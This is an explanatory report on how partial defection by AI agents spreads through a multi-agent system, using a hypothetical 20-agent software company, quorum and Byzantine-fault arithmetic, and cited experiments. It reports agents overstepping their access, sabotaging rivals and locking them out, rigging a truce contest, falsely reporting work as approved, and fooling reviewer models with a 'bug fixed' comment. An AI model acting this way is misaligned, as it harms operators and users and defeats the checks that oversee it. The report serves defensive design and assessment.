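# How far a partial defection by one AI agent or unit can undermine a wider system

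## What partial defection is and how its damage is counted

Partial defection occurs when some of the agents in a deployment act against their instructions or their operator's rules while the rest, at least initially, still follow theirs. The agents can be computer programs, robots or people. Those that break with their instructions or rules are called defectors, whatever the cause, and the others are called loyal agents for as long as they keep following theirs. A few defectors may cause damage that takes an afternoon to repair, or they may bring down the whole system, so an assessor cannot predict the damage from the number of defectors alone. The problem is no longer hypothetical. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate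 a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Some of the vocabulary for defection is older than AI agents. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a battle plan by messenger while traitors among them try to confuse the loyal ones. The generals stand for computer components, and engineers still use "Byzantine fault" for a fault in which a component may behave in any way, including sending different false messages to different peers. Defection can also be narrower, as when an agent skips one required test but does everything else correctly.

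### How a deployment of many agents works

The AI agents now in commercial use consist of a large language model and software that lets the model act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, describes a cycle in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool, and the model uses the result to plan again. A tool might run a command, edit a file or send an email. Permissions determine which tools an agent can use and on which data.

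In the same account, a system is multi-agent once two or more agents can affect each other's actions or knowledge. They can do this through direct messages or through a file that one agent writes and another reads. The agents can share a design, as when an operator starts many copies of one agent, each with its own working context.

Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents. Coding was the exception, because commercial coding products start extra agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for one such product, describes shared tasks, messages between agents and central management, and warns that the feature is experimental and off by default. In *Claude Code Swarms*, the engineer Osmani lists the feature's parts as a lead that creates the team,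 teammates that do the work, a common task list, and a mailbox through which teammates can write to one another and to the lead.

### A company with 20 agents

A hypothetical software company on that pattern has 20 agents. One is the coordinator, which assigns work to the others and combines their results. Twelve are workers, which write and repair code, each with permission to change its own part of the company's software. Seven are reviewers, which vote on finished changes. A release goes out once five reviewers approve, so five is the quorum, the number of agents that must agree before a decision takes effect. All 20 agents read and can add to one shared record, which holds the code, the task list and the agents' notes to each other.

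The agents' exposure to one another depends on who can reach whom. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, represent permission to send messages as an on/off switch for each ordered pair of agents. If all 20 agents in the company may write to one another, 20 × 19 = 380 switches are on. If workers and reviewers may exchange messages only with the coordinator, 38 are on. The shared record undoes much of this tenfold reduction, because a note from one worker still reaches the other 19 agents once they read the record. *Terrarium* (2025) tested agents that collaborate through similar shared message spaces, called blackboards. One adversarial agent was enough to misalign the entire system, although it could only alter messages on its own blackboard and state its own preferences.

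### Why agents defect

Some defections begin as plain errors, without anyone attacking the system. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. When o3 asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look the list up, the Claude agent created an empty file with that name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that four agents searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them the list did not exist.

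Outside compromise is the cause of partial defection that security researchers study most. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on multi-agent systems, simulates it by adding malicious text to one agent's standing instructions and leaving the other agents unchanged. Real attackers can start with different kinds of access. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish attackers who control outside content that the agents read from those who act as ordinary users, those who control a member agent, and those who control shared components such as the coordinator or the record.

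Instructions can also conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which three copies of the same model, at first unaware of each other, each had to port the same Python program to a different language. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage their rivals. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as a rival's. The agents eventually reached a truce in 98% of the runs with the newer Mythos 5, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Each agent was still pursuing its assigned task, but an operator whose rules forbid sabotage would count all three as defectors.

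Finally, an agent may break a rule in pursuit of a goal even when nobody has tampered with it or given it a competing goal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) records agents that searched their peers' directories, or contacted web services despite a restriction on web access, when they could not reach their goal. OWASP (2025), a non-profit body that publishes lists of software security risks, puts such "rogue agents" in a separate category from poisoned memory and forged messages. From outside, this behaviour is hard to tell from error. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* also describes a specialist agent that reported a document as "Approved and filed" when its lead could find no record of any approval, a report that either a confused or a deceptive agent could have made.

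The cause of a defection may make no difference to the size of the damage. If a worker wipes the customer database, the company pays the same to restore it whether the worker misread a task or obeyed an intruder. Malice is also not reliably worse than selfishness. *Even More Deception* (2026) had language models play a hidden-role game in which one player, the seer, can check the others. The share of the seer's statements that contained useful disclosures was 53% with a benevolent objective, 45% with a malevolent one and 37% with a merely individualistic one. One parlour game is weak evidence about a software company, but it does count against screening only for hostile agents. The cause does matter when forecasting how many agents will defect, since a corrupted note that all 20 agents read can lead more of them to defect than one agent's mistake can.

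### Loyal does not mean right

The definition takes the operator's point of view, so a refusal can be a defection. Suppose the company's rules say that reviewers must approve any change that passes the automatic tests, and one reviewer withholds approval because the change would expose customers' passwords. That reviewer is a defector, even though its six loyal colleagues are helping to cause the leak. Anthropic notes that it is sometimes best for a model to stop following an instruction, and Huang and colleagues list over-adherence as a risk, meaning that agents carry out outdated or unsafe directives when they should ask for confirmation. Below, "loyal" means only obedient. Whether a refusal was justified needs a separate judgement, and that question is most pressing for armed units.

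### Three routes from a few defectors to the whole

A defector does direct damage when it causes harm with its own access and without changing any other agent's behaviour, like the worker that wipes the database. Direct damage is the only one of the three routes that an operator can estimate by testing agents individually. Individual tests can mislead about the other two because a group does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members, as Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

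Defectors can also spoil a joint decision. The result may be a blocked decision, in which the group settles nothing in time, or a corrupted decision, in which it settles on an outcome that its rules should have excluded. Three reviewers who never approve anything can block every release, whatever their access to the code, because they leave only four willing votes, one short of the quorum.

Recruitment occurs when a loyal agent becomes a defector after contact with defectors or their work. For example, a worker might write in the shared record that the tests are broken and everyone should skip them. Each worker that reads the note and skips its tests, against the company's rules, is a recruit.

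Some harm falls between these routes. If a defector records a false description of how two programs connect, a loyal colleague may rely on it and write useless code. The colleague has broken no rule, so an assessor should not count it as a defector. The assessor should attribute the wasted work to the original defector and list it separately from the damage that defector did directly.

### What to count

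The assessor should measure direct damage as loss per defector, which is the total loss in money, repair hours or exposed records divided by the number of defectors that caused it. If the coordinator causes a loss of $390,000 and one worker causes a loss of $10,000, the mean of $200,000 describes neither, so the assessor should also report the loss for each role and the worst case. Before any loss has occurred, the assessor can use an agent's access as a proxy. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assigns every resource a weight between 0 and 1 for its potential harm and gives every agent a budget for the total weight it may use. A worker that has used 0.3 of a 0.5 budget can still reach only resources that weigh 0.2 or less and that its permissions cover.

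Damage to joint decisions is measured by the share that fail, with blocked and corrupted decisions counted separately. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses this method. Its agents propose numbers over up to 50 rounds, and the game stops once two-thirds of them vote to stop. The result is valid if all loyal agents then hold the same number and one of them proposed it at the start, invalid if the game stops otherwise, and absent if the rounds run out. In 600 runs with no defectors, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The models were small (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B), and stronger ones may do far better, but the result shows why an assessor needs a baseline failure rate. If 4 releases in 100 fail when every agent is loyal and 30 in 100 fail with two defectors present, the defectors account for 26 of the 30 failures.

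Recruitment raises the final share of defectors, which is the number of defectors at the end of a run divided by the number of agents. One defector among the 20 is a share of 5% at the start, and if it recruits eleven others, the final share is 60%. Yang and colleagues warn that the number of agents can also change, because in some systems agents create more agents during a run. The share can rise without recruitment too, because agents that share a model, a prompt, an input or an environment can fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Anderson therefore distinguishes defection that spreads from agent to agent from defection that a feature of the environment causes in many agents together. Anthropic reports a harmless example of how alike such agents can be, in which 18 of 30 agents that ran on one model and started work at the same time gave a new branch of the code exactly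 the same name.

A single score cannot replace the three figures, as some invented cases about the 20-agent company show. Each case covers a period in which the company planned ten releases.

| Case | Direct loss per defector | Failed decisions | Defectors, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker wipes the customer database | $400,000 | 0 of 10 | 1 to 1 (5%) |
| Three reviewers refuse every release | $0 | 10 of 10, all blocked | 3 to 3 (15%) |
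| One worker's note leads eleven others to skip tests; staff notice before any harm | $0 | 0 of 10 | 1 to 12 (60%) |

The most common term in the literature, "blast radius", has this problem. In *Bounded Agents* it means the resources that one agent can reach. In *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) it means the number of agents that an attack ultimately compromises, and an attack succeeds only if that number exceeds one. The second definition would therefore count the wiped database as a failed attack, even though it would be a disaster by the first.

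The routes do affect one another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) observes that the classical theory of joint decisions assumes a fixed, known number of faulty members, which recruitment can change during a run. Two defecting reviewers leave the company exactly the five votes it needs; if they recruit one more, releases stop. An assessor can find out which route produced a given loss by repeating the run with the relevant link cut, a comparison that Yang and colleagues recommend. If the harm shrinks or vanishes, it depended on that link. The method does not work for an attack on a quorum, because cutting the links between voters also removes the joint decision.

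### The questions an assessor asks

To judge how far a defection could reach in the 20-agent company, an assessor has to answer these questions, and the later answers lean on the earlier ones:

1. What could a single defector do as a worker, as a reviewer or as the coordinator?
2. How many of the seven reviewers can defect before releases stall or a forbidden one goes out?
3. When one agent defects, do the agents that read its messages and notes follow, and how many does each defector recruit?
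4. Could a small group that never changes its behaviour shift the habits of all 20?
5. Do the answers from experiments fit what agents did in the July 2026 attack?
6. What changes when the agents are robots or armed units, and when a refusal may be right?
7. Which designs keep a defection where it started, and which tests would reveal that they fail?
8. Who may stop an agent, who may overrule it, and to whom can an agent or an employee report a defection?

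## What one defector can do from its place in the system

The harm one defector can do depends largely on its position in the system. An assessor can trace the agent's reach by listing what it can change, who relies on its output, who checks that output, and which steps cannot proceed without it.

An agent's permissions determine what it can change, and they may be much broader than its job requires. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents in a live laboratory, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as adversaries. The agents had persistent memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file systems and a shell, which runs the commands its user enters. An agent with a shell can change anything its account on the machine can change, even if its only task is to answer email.

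An assessor needs several passes to find out who relies on an agent. If a worker maintains the login code, the assessor lists the programs that call it, then the programs that call those, and continues until nothing further depends on the result or the path reaches a check. A check counts only if it lies on that path. The seven reviewers in the 20-agent company would see a faulty login program before its release, but not a command that a worker runs directly on the customer database, as in the earlier example of the wiped database.

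### A worker, a reviewer and the coordinator

For the three roles in the company, the lists come out as follows.

| | Worker | Reviewer | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Its own part of the software; notes in the shared record | Its own vote; notes in the shared record | Every task assignment; the combined results; notes in the shared record |
| Who relies on it | Workers whose code calls its part | The company, for one vote in seven | All 12 workers, for their tasks; the reviewers, for the material they vote on |
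| Who checks it | The seven reviewers, for code only | Nobody, though six other votes dilute its own | The reviewers, for the finished change only |
| What stops without it | Repairs to its own part | Nothing | All new work |

A defecting reviewer can do the least damage. If it refuses every release, the other six reviewers can still reach the quorum of five. If it approves everything, it weakens the check without removing it. Suppose each loyal reviewer misses a bad change one time in five, independently of the others. With seven loyal reviewers, at least five must miss the same bad change before it goes out, which happens 0.47% of the time. A defector that always approves supplies one of the five votes, so only four of the other six need to miss the change. The chance rises to 1.7%, more than three times as high.

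The coordinator can do harm that the reviewers would struggle to notice. Suppose it tells a worker to remove the limit on password attempts, and also writes the task description that the reviewers check the code against. The worker obeys and the code matches the description, so seven loyal reviewers can approve a harmful change while following their own rules correctly. To catch it, they would need to see the original request from the customer or a manager.

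Restricting who may message whom shifts reach from the workers to the coordinator. If workers and reviewers may write only to the coordinator, a defecting worker can message one agent directly instead of 19. But a defecting coordinator can then withhold or alter every message between the other 19, who can compare notes only through the shared record. A hub in a large population can have some of this influence through its connections alone, even without authority to assign work, and any agent can stall work if the rules are unclear about who may overrule it.

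### How persistence wears down a check

A check that catches most bad outputs can still fail against an agent that keeps trying. Suppose a worker's code passes through two independent checks, each of which catches 80% of bad changes. Each check misses 20%, so both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If a defector submits 50 bad changes, the chance that the checks stop all of them is 0.96^50, or about 13%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 87%. In general, with k independent checks that each miss a share m of bad outputs, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

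1 − (1 − m^k)^n.

A third check of the same quality would cut the risk from 87% to 33%, and the company would need five such checks to keep it below 5%.

Reacting to failed attempts takes much less effort than adding checks. On average, the two checks catch 48 of the 50 bad changes, but the 87% chance that at least one gets through assumes that nobody acts on those catches. If the company suspends a worker after the first bad change it catches, the chance falls to 4%. If it waits for the third, the chance is 11.5%. But loyal workers also make mistakes. A loyal worker that gets one change in 20 wrong has a 91% chance of being suspended within 50 changes if the company suspends workers after the first catch, so that rule is practical only if suspensions are brief and someone investigates the cause.

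By the same arithmetic, the defecting reviewer looks worse than it did above. Suppose the company's loyal workers submit 50 bad changes in a year through honest error. With seven loyal reviewers, the chance that at least one of these changes reaches customers is about 21%. If one of the reviewers approves everything, the chance rises to about 57%, even though the defector has written no code.

These figures hold only if the checks fail independently. If the second check misses exactly the changes that the first one misses, 20% get through, and a defector with 50 attempts is almost certain to succeed. Reviewers that run on the same model probably fall between these two cases. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, more than half chose to build one of two kinds of program. The agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, even though they could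 have warned one another.

### Six small systems with one faulty agent each

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured the effect of a single bad member by putting one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems of two to five agents. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released before 2025, so the figures are now history. The six systems represent three structures:

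- In a linear system, work passes one way down a chain. MetaGPT imitates a software company with five agents, and Self-collaboration has an analyst, a coder and a tester.
- In a flat system, the agents exchange messages in both directions as peers. Camel pairs an agent that gives instructions with one that carries them out, and SPP has a single model play two to five characters.
- In a hierarchical system, one agent stands above others and draws on their work. MAD has two debaters and a judge, and AgentVerse has four agents, including a solver and a critic.

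The faulty agent in the main experiments was always one that did the work itself, such as the coder or a debater. Huang and colleagues produced the faults in two ways. In one, a language model rewrote the agent's standing instructions so that it kept doing its job but introduced errors that were hard to notice. In the other, a program intercepted the agent's messages and corrupted a set proportion of the lines, by default 20% in every message. The other agents had no warning.

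The systems did four tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. They wrote code for 164 programming problems, answered 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translated 100 ambiguous sentences, and judged which of two chatbot answers was better in 80 cases. The table gives the number of points lost, averaged over both kinds of fault.

| Structure | Loss with GPT-3.5 | Loss with GPT-4o | Average loss |
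|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Flat | 12.3 | 8.8 | 10.5 |
| Linear | 17.4 | 30.1 | 23.7 |

The better model did not make the chain safer. With the rewritten instructions, the linear systems fell from 67.2 points to 30.1 on GPT-4o, below the 38.2 they scored on GPT-3.5 with the same kind of fault. GPT-4o followed the instructions more faithfully than GPT-3.5 did, and its errors were harder to spot. Upgrading the model therefore does not necessarily reduce the damage a defector can do, because it improves the defector as well as the other agents.

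The other agents absorbed much of the damage. When a single GPT-3.5 agent worked alone, faulty instructions cut its score from 48.0 points to 21.7. This 26-point loss was larger than that of any of the three structures on the same model. The loss also varied by task, and it was largest for code, which is what a software company produces. Scores fell by an average of 22.6 points on code, 9.9 on arithmetic, 5.4 on judging answers and 4.7 on translation.

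Scores also fell as the defector misbehaved more often. On the coding problems with GPT-3.5, the average score was 64.7 with no faults, 60.6 when one in five of the faulty agent's messages contained errors, 52.9 at two in five, 47.5 at three in five and 39.2 when all of them did. Adding more errors to each message had less effect beyond a certain point. With one message in five faulty, the systems scored about the same whether 40% or 60% of the lines were wrong. Huang and colleagues explain that the other agents notice a badly broken message and ask for corrections. A few systems improved under attack, because an obvious planted error led the agents to re-examine the code and fix an older mistake as well.

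The most dangerous defector in these experiments is therefore one whose errors look like ordinary work. When one message in five was faulty, the average score fell by four points, which might not stand out from normal variation. But if a single bad release can expose customer data, the persistence calculation matters more than the average score.

### What the checks caught

Huang and colleagues compared errors that break the rules of the programming language with errors that leave the code valid but make it do the wrong thing. Invalid code barely lowered Self-collaboration's score, from 76.2 with no faults to 75.6, because the system ran programs through a compiler, which rejects such code. When the code was valid but wrong, the score fell to 40.9. A compiler does not share a language model's blind spots, so it is close to an independent check, but only for the errors it can detect.

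Language-model reviewers were easier to mislead. In one example, a system found a bug in some code, then accepted the same code once someone added a comment saying the bug was fixed. Huang and colleagues report that this kind of comment worked on all six systems. This suggests that a company whose reviewers all use language models can't safely multiply their miss rates as though they were independent.

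Two repairs recovered most of the lost performance. The Challenger adds an instruction for every agent to question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects it before delivery. The scores below are for Self-collaboration on the coding problems, where the system scored 76.2 without faults or repairs.

| Kind of fault | No repair | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
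|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Corrupted messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With both repairs, the system recovered 96.4% of the loss from rewritten instructions and 93% of the loss from corrupted messages. The Challenger had almost no side effects, lowering performance by 1.6 points when no agent was faulty. The Inspector calls for more caution because it can rewrite every message, so it can affect more of the system than any worker can. Huang and colleagues did not test a faulty Inspector. In the 20-agent company, the assessor would need to list it alongside the coordinator.

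### How much six systems can establish

The ranking of structures is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two systems represent each structure, and SPP and Self-collaboration took part only in the coding task. On the other three tasks, MetaGPT was the only linear system and Camel the only flat one. The systems also differ in their prompts, tools and number of agents, and any of these could explain a difference in the averages that appears to come from structure.

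The coding results show how large those other differences can be. With corrupted messages on GPT-3.5, MetaGPT, a linear system, fell from 50.0 to 26.8, and AgentVerse, a hierarchical one, fell from 72.6 to 49.4. Both lost 23.2 points. MAD, which is also hierarchical, lost only 8.5, so the hierarchical average depends heavily on MAD. Its judge sees two competing answers to every problem, and the second answer, rather than the judge's rank, may be what protects the system.

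Huang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which four GPT-3.5 agents worked on the arithmetic questions either under one leader or as equals who all exchanged answers. The group with a leader lost 6 and 8 points under the two kinds of fault, and the group of equals lost 8 and 12. The test had 50 questions worth two points each, so the leader's advantage was one question under the first fault and two under the second.

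More importantly, the leader was never faulty in the main comparison. When Huang and colleagues moved the fault to the agent that hands out the work, the coding score was 25.3 in Camel, against 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. Each gap is only seven or eight problems out of 164, so chance could explain either one. A test with two faulty agents in AgentVerse gives a stronger hint. When the faults came from rewritten instructions, the system correctly answered 8 of the 50 arithmetic questions with only the solver faulty, 7 when the critic was faulty too, and 1 when the second faulty agent was the planner. These results suggest that a hierarchy protects against a bad worker but offers little protection against a bad coordinator.

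Huang and colleagues repeated some of the tests on other models. On LLaMA-3.1-70B with rewritten instructions, the hierarchical systems lost 9.2 points, the flat ones 37.8 and the linear ones 61.9. With corrupted messages, the hierarchical systems again lost the least, 20.5 points, but the flat ones lost more than the linear ones, 40.2 against 35.1. On OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, the hierarchical systems lost 18 or 4 points in arithmetic, depending on the kind of fault, while the linear ones lost up to 64. The advantage of the hierarchical systems carries over to other models of that period, although its size varies widely.

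*ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested larger groups, of 10 to 20 agents. The agents discuss a question for three rounds and settle it by majority vote, and in each round every agent has the same probability of giving a random answer. Resilience is the average accuracy across all error probabilities from 0 to 1, divided by the accuracy without errors, so a group that scores 0.8 keeps 80% of its normal accuracy on average. Resilience generally rose with the number of agents and the number of links between them. Among groups with the same number of agents and links, one built around a single central agent was less resilient than one that spread its links over several levels.

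The two studies can be reconciled because Zhou and colleagues let the central agent fail as often as any other, whereas Huang and colleagues kept it loyal in their main comparison. A central agent helps the system only while it can be trusted, and does harm once it fails. However, *ResMAS* does not show how much damage a deliberate defector would do, because its faulty agents gave random answers rather than answers chosen to deceive. Its main model, Qwen2.5-32B, is also from 2024.

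### One lying source among four

Current models may be better at noticing a defector than the models in those experiments were. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which a Claude model had to make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scouts, simple scripts that each reported part of the truth. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable.

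Anthropic compared the models with two fixed strategies, one that trusted every scout and one that ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the ideal result. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while accuracy among the Sonnet models fell as low as 62%. Some of the mistakes might have happened even with four honest scouts, so the liar may not have caused all of them.

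The liar in this test was also easier to catch than a competent defector would be. It did not change its behaviour when another scout contradicted it, and it never had sole knowledge of anything important for long. A worker in the 20-agent company may be the only agent that knows its part of the software, and then no colleague's report can contradict its claims. The assessor can look for such cases by marking every single-source fact in the shared record that a decision depends on.

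Making agents more suspicious in general is a risky remedy. Agents that discount a lone dissenter would resist a lone liar better, but they would ignore a lone reviewer that had found a real flaw. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

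### When agents can lock each other out

In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, three copies of a model each had to port the same program to a different language. Each copy had its own machine, but the program was on a shared server where all three had administrator rights, so any of them could revoke the others' access. Their tasks didn't require this power, so a list of what each agent could reach would have omitted it if it were based on job descriptions.

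Anthropic ran the conflict 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. A run ended by force if one agent locked out its rivals, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way out. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached an ending within two hours.

The high truce rate gives an operator only limited reassurance, because it measures only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first locked the others out and later restored their access as part of a truce. On a live service, the lockout could already have caused harm by then. Anthropic notes that more capable models were not necessarily more cooperative and could take forceful action faster. If one worker in the 20-agent company had administrator rights on a server shared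 by all the workers, it could stop the other eleven without touching their code, so the reviewers would have nothing to vote on.

Agents can also depart from their instructions when they make a truce. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest version of the program would win. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their ports. The conflict on the server ended, but two of the three users did not get the program they had requested, and no human had made that decision.

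## How many defectors a joint decision can withstand

Seven reviewers can withstand three defectors if a trusted program counts their votes. They can withstand only two if they learn each other's votes by message, because a defector can then send different votes to different colleagues. The proofs of both limits take the number of defectors as given. A fault that the reviewers share, such as a misleading prompt or a weakness in the model they all use, can affect all seven at once, and then neither limit offers any protection.

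### Votes that one program counts

In the simplest case, each reviewer works out an answer alone and submits it to a program that adopts the majority's choice. Suppose f of the n reviewers are defectors. If all the loyal reviewers find the right answer, it receives n − f votes. The defectors do the most damage by all voting for the same wrong answer, which then receives f votes. The right answer wins as long as n − f is larger than f, so n must be at least 2f + 1. If three of seven reviewers defect, the right answer wins by four votes to three.

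Loyal voters may also disagree among themselves. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal members are almost evenly divided, in which case neither option could be called bad. This is reasonable for generals choosing between attack and retreat, but less reassuring for code reviewers, who may be evenly divided because half of them missed a flaw.

The 20-agent company requires approval from five of its seven reviewers, which is more than a majority. If a release needs approval from q of n reviewers, n − q + 1 defectors can block it by withholding approval, and q defectors can approve a forbidden release on their own. For seven reviewers, the numbers are as follows.

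| Approvals required | Defectors needed to block every release | Defectors needed to approve a forbidden release alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 |

The two numbers in each row add up to eight, so a higher quorum that makes it harder for defectors to corrupt a decision always makes it easier for them to block one. Mistakes by loyal reviewers also help the defectors. If each loyal reviewer again independently misses a bad change one time in five, then with a quorum of five, a bad change has a 5.8% chance of passing with two defectors that approve everything, 18% with three and 49% with four.

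### Votes that travel by message

Without a trusted counter, each reviewer has to collect the others' votes itself, and a defector may tell one colleague "approve" and another "reject". Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that the loyal members can be sure of agreeing only if there are at least 3f + 1 members in total, where f is the number of defectors. According to Microsoft's summary of the paper, engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

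The proof is easier to follow when described in terms of generals. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who can then compare notes. For the procedure to succeed, all loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. A vote is a series of such orders, with each voter taking a turn as commander and telling the others what to record as his vote.

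With three generals and one traitor, no procedure can meet both conditions. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully reports his order to the first. The first lieutenant receives the same two messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must follow his own order and retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Pease and colleagues proved that no number of further rounds of messages helps.

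Larger groups fail for the same reason once a third of their members are traitors. For example, no procedure lets six generals withstand two traitors. If one did, three generals could follow it by each playing two of the six parts. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the procedure would still work and the three generals could withstand one traitor, which is impossible.

A fourth general is enough to defeat one traitor. The three lieutenants tell each other which order they received, and each follows the majority among his own order and the two reported to him. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true orders and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they see the same three orders and make the same choice. They retreat if no order has a majority.

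Withstanding f traitors takes f + 1 rounds of messages, and the number of messages grows quickly with f. Under Lamport and colleagues' procedure, seven reviewers guarding against two defectors would need 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages to settle what one reviewer voted, and 1,092 to settle all seven votes. Later algorithms are much more efficient. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* describes one that works with up to (n − 1)/3 faulty members in a group of n, rounded down, which again is two out of seven. A 2015 review of their work, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, reports that they measured a slowdown of about 3%.

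### Why the quorum is five

The same limit follows from counting how many members two quorums must share. Suppose the reviewers have to choose between two versions of a release, A and B, and each loyal reviewer approves only one. If four approvals were enough, one defector could get both versions approved. Three loyal reviewers could approve A and the other three B, while the defector tells each group that it agrees with them, so that each group counts four approvals.

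With seven reviewers and a quorum of five, two defectors cannot get two conflicting versions approved. Any two groups of five reviewers have at least three members in common. At most two of those are defectors, so at least one is loyal, and a loyal reviewer does not approve both versions.

Any two groups of q members out of n share at least 2q − n members. For that overlap to always include a loyal member, 2q − n must be larger than f, the number of defectors, so q must be larger than (n + f)/2. The loyal members must also be able to form a quorum without the defectors, so q can be at most n − f. Both conditions can hold only if n − f is larger than (n + f)/2, which simplifies to n > 3f. For seven reviewers and two defectors, q must be more than 4.5 and no more than 5, so five is the only quorum that works.

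Three defectors can block every release, and they can also cause a split. If two loyal reviewers approve A and two approve B, the defectors can tell each pair they agree, so each pair counts five approvals. Part of the company might then install A while another part installs B.

### What the limits take for granted

Lamport and colleagues' proof that a solution exists assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when a message is missing. The last assumption is hard to satisfy on the internet, where a silent agent looks the same as a slow one. Castro and Liskov point out that if a system relies on time limits to stay correct, an attacker can corrupt its decisions by delaying loyal members, which is generally easier than taking control of one. Their algorithm avoids this weakness because its decisions stay consistent however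 late the messages are.

Digital signatures relax the limit. If nobody can forge another member's signature, a defector can't misreport what a colleague said without exposing itself. Pease and colleagues show that the loyal members can then agree on what everyone said, however many defectors there are. But Microsoft's summary gives 2f + 1 as the number of processors needed with signatures. The two results are compatible if signatures guarantee only that everyone sees the same list of votes, because the loyal members still need a majority on that list to control the outcome. In the 20-agent company, a shared record could have the same effect if nobody could alter a recorded vote, but whoever controlled the record could then overrule seven loyal reviewers.

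The limits also assume that every member can reach every other directly. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites an older result for networks where some members can't. To withstand f defectors, such a network must have at least 3f + 1 members, and splitting it must require removing more than 2f of them. If the company's agents may write only to the coordinator, removing that one agent splits the network, so the guarantee covers no defectors. If all 20 agents could message each other directly, it would cover six.

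Finally, f must stay within its limit for the whole decision. Recruitment can push it past the limit halfway through.

### Discarding extreme values

Some joint decisions produce a number, such as how many hours to test a release. Lamport and colleagues proved that agreeing approximately on a number is no easier than agreeing exactly on a single choice. Even if generals only need to attack within ten minutes of each other, more than two-thirds of them must be loyal.

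In a common method for such decisions, each agent discards the f highest and f lowest values it has received and averages the rest. Engineers call this family of filters mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR), and some use them in robot teams. Suppose five loyal reviewers propose 20, 22, 23, 25 and 26 hours, and two defectors each propose 100. The plain average is 45.1 hours. With f set to two, the filter keeps 23, 25 and 26, which average 24.7.

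The filtered average always stays within the range of the loyal proposals. If a defector's value survives the filter, the filter has discarded f values that are at least as high. At most f − 1 of these came from other defectors, so at least one came from a loyal agent, and the surviving value is no higher than that agent's. The same argument applies to low values.

Defectors can still send different numbers to different colleagues. If they tell some reviewers 0 instead of 100, those reviewers keep 20, 22 and 23 and arrive at 21.7 hours, while the others arrive at 24.7. The loyal reviewers are then 3 hours apart, compared with up to 6 hours in their original proposals, and further rounds bring them closer. Defectors can also shift the result without standing out. If both propose 26 hours, the filtered average is again 24.7, about an hour and a half above the loyal reviewers' average of 23.2.

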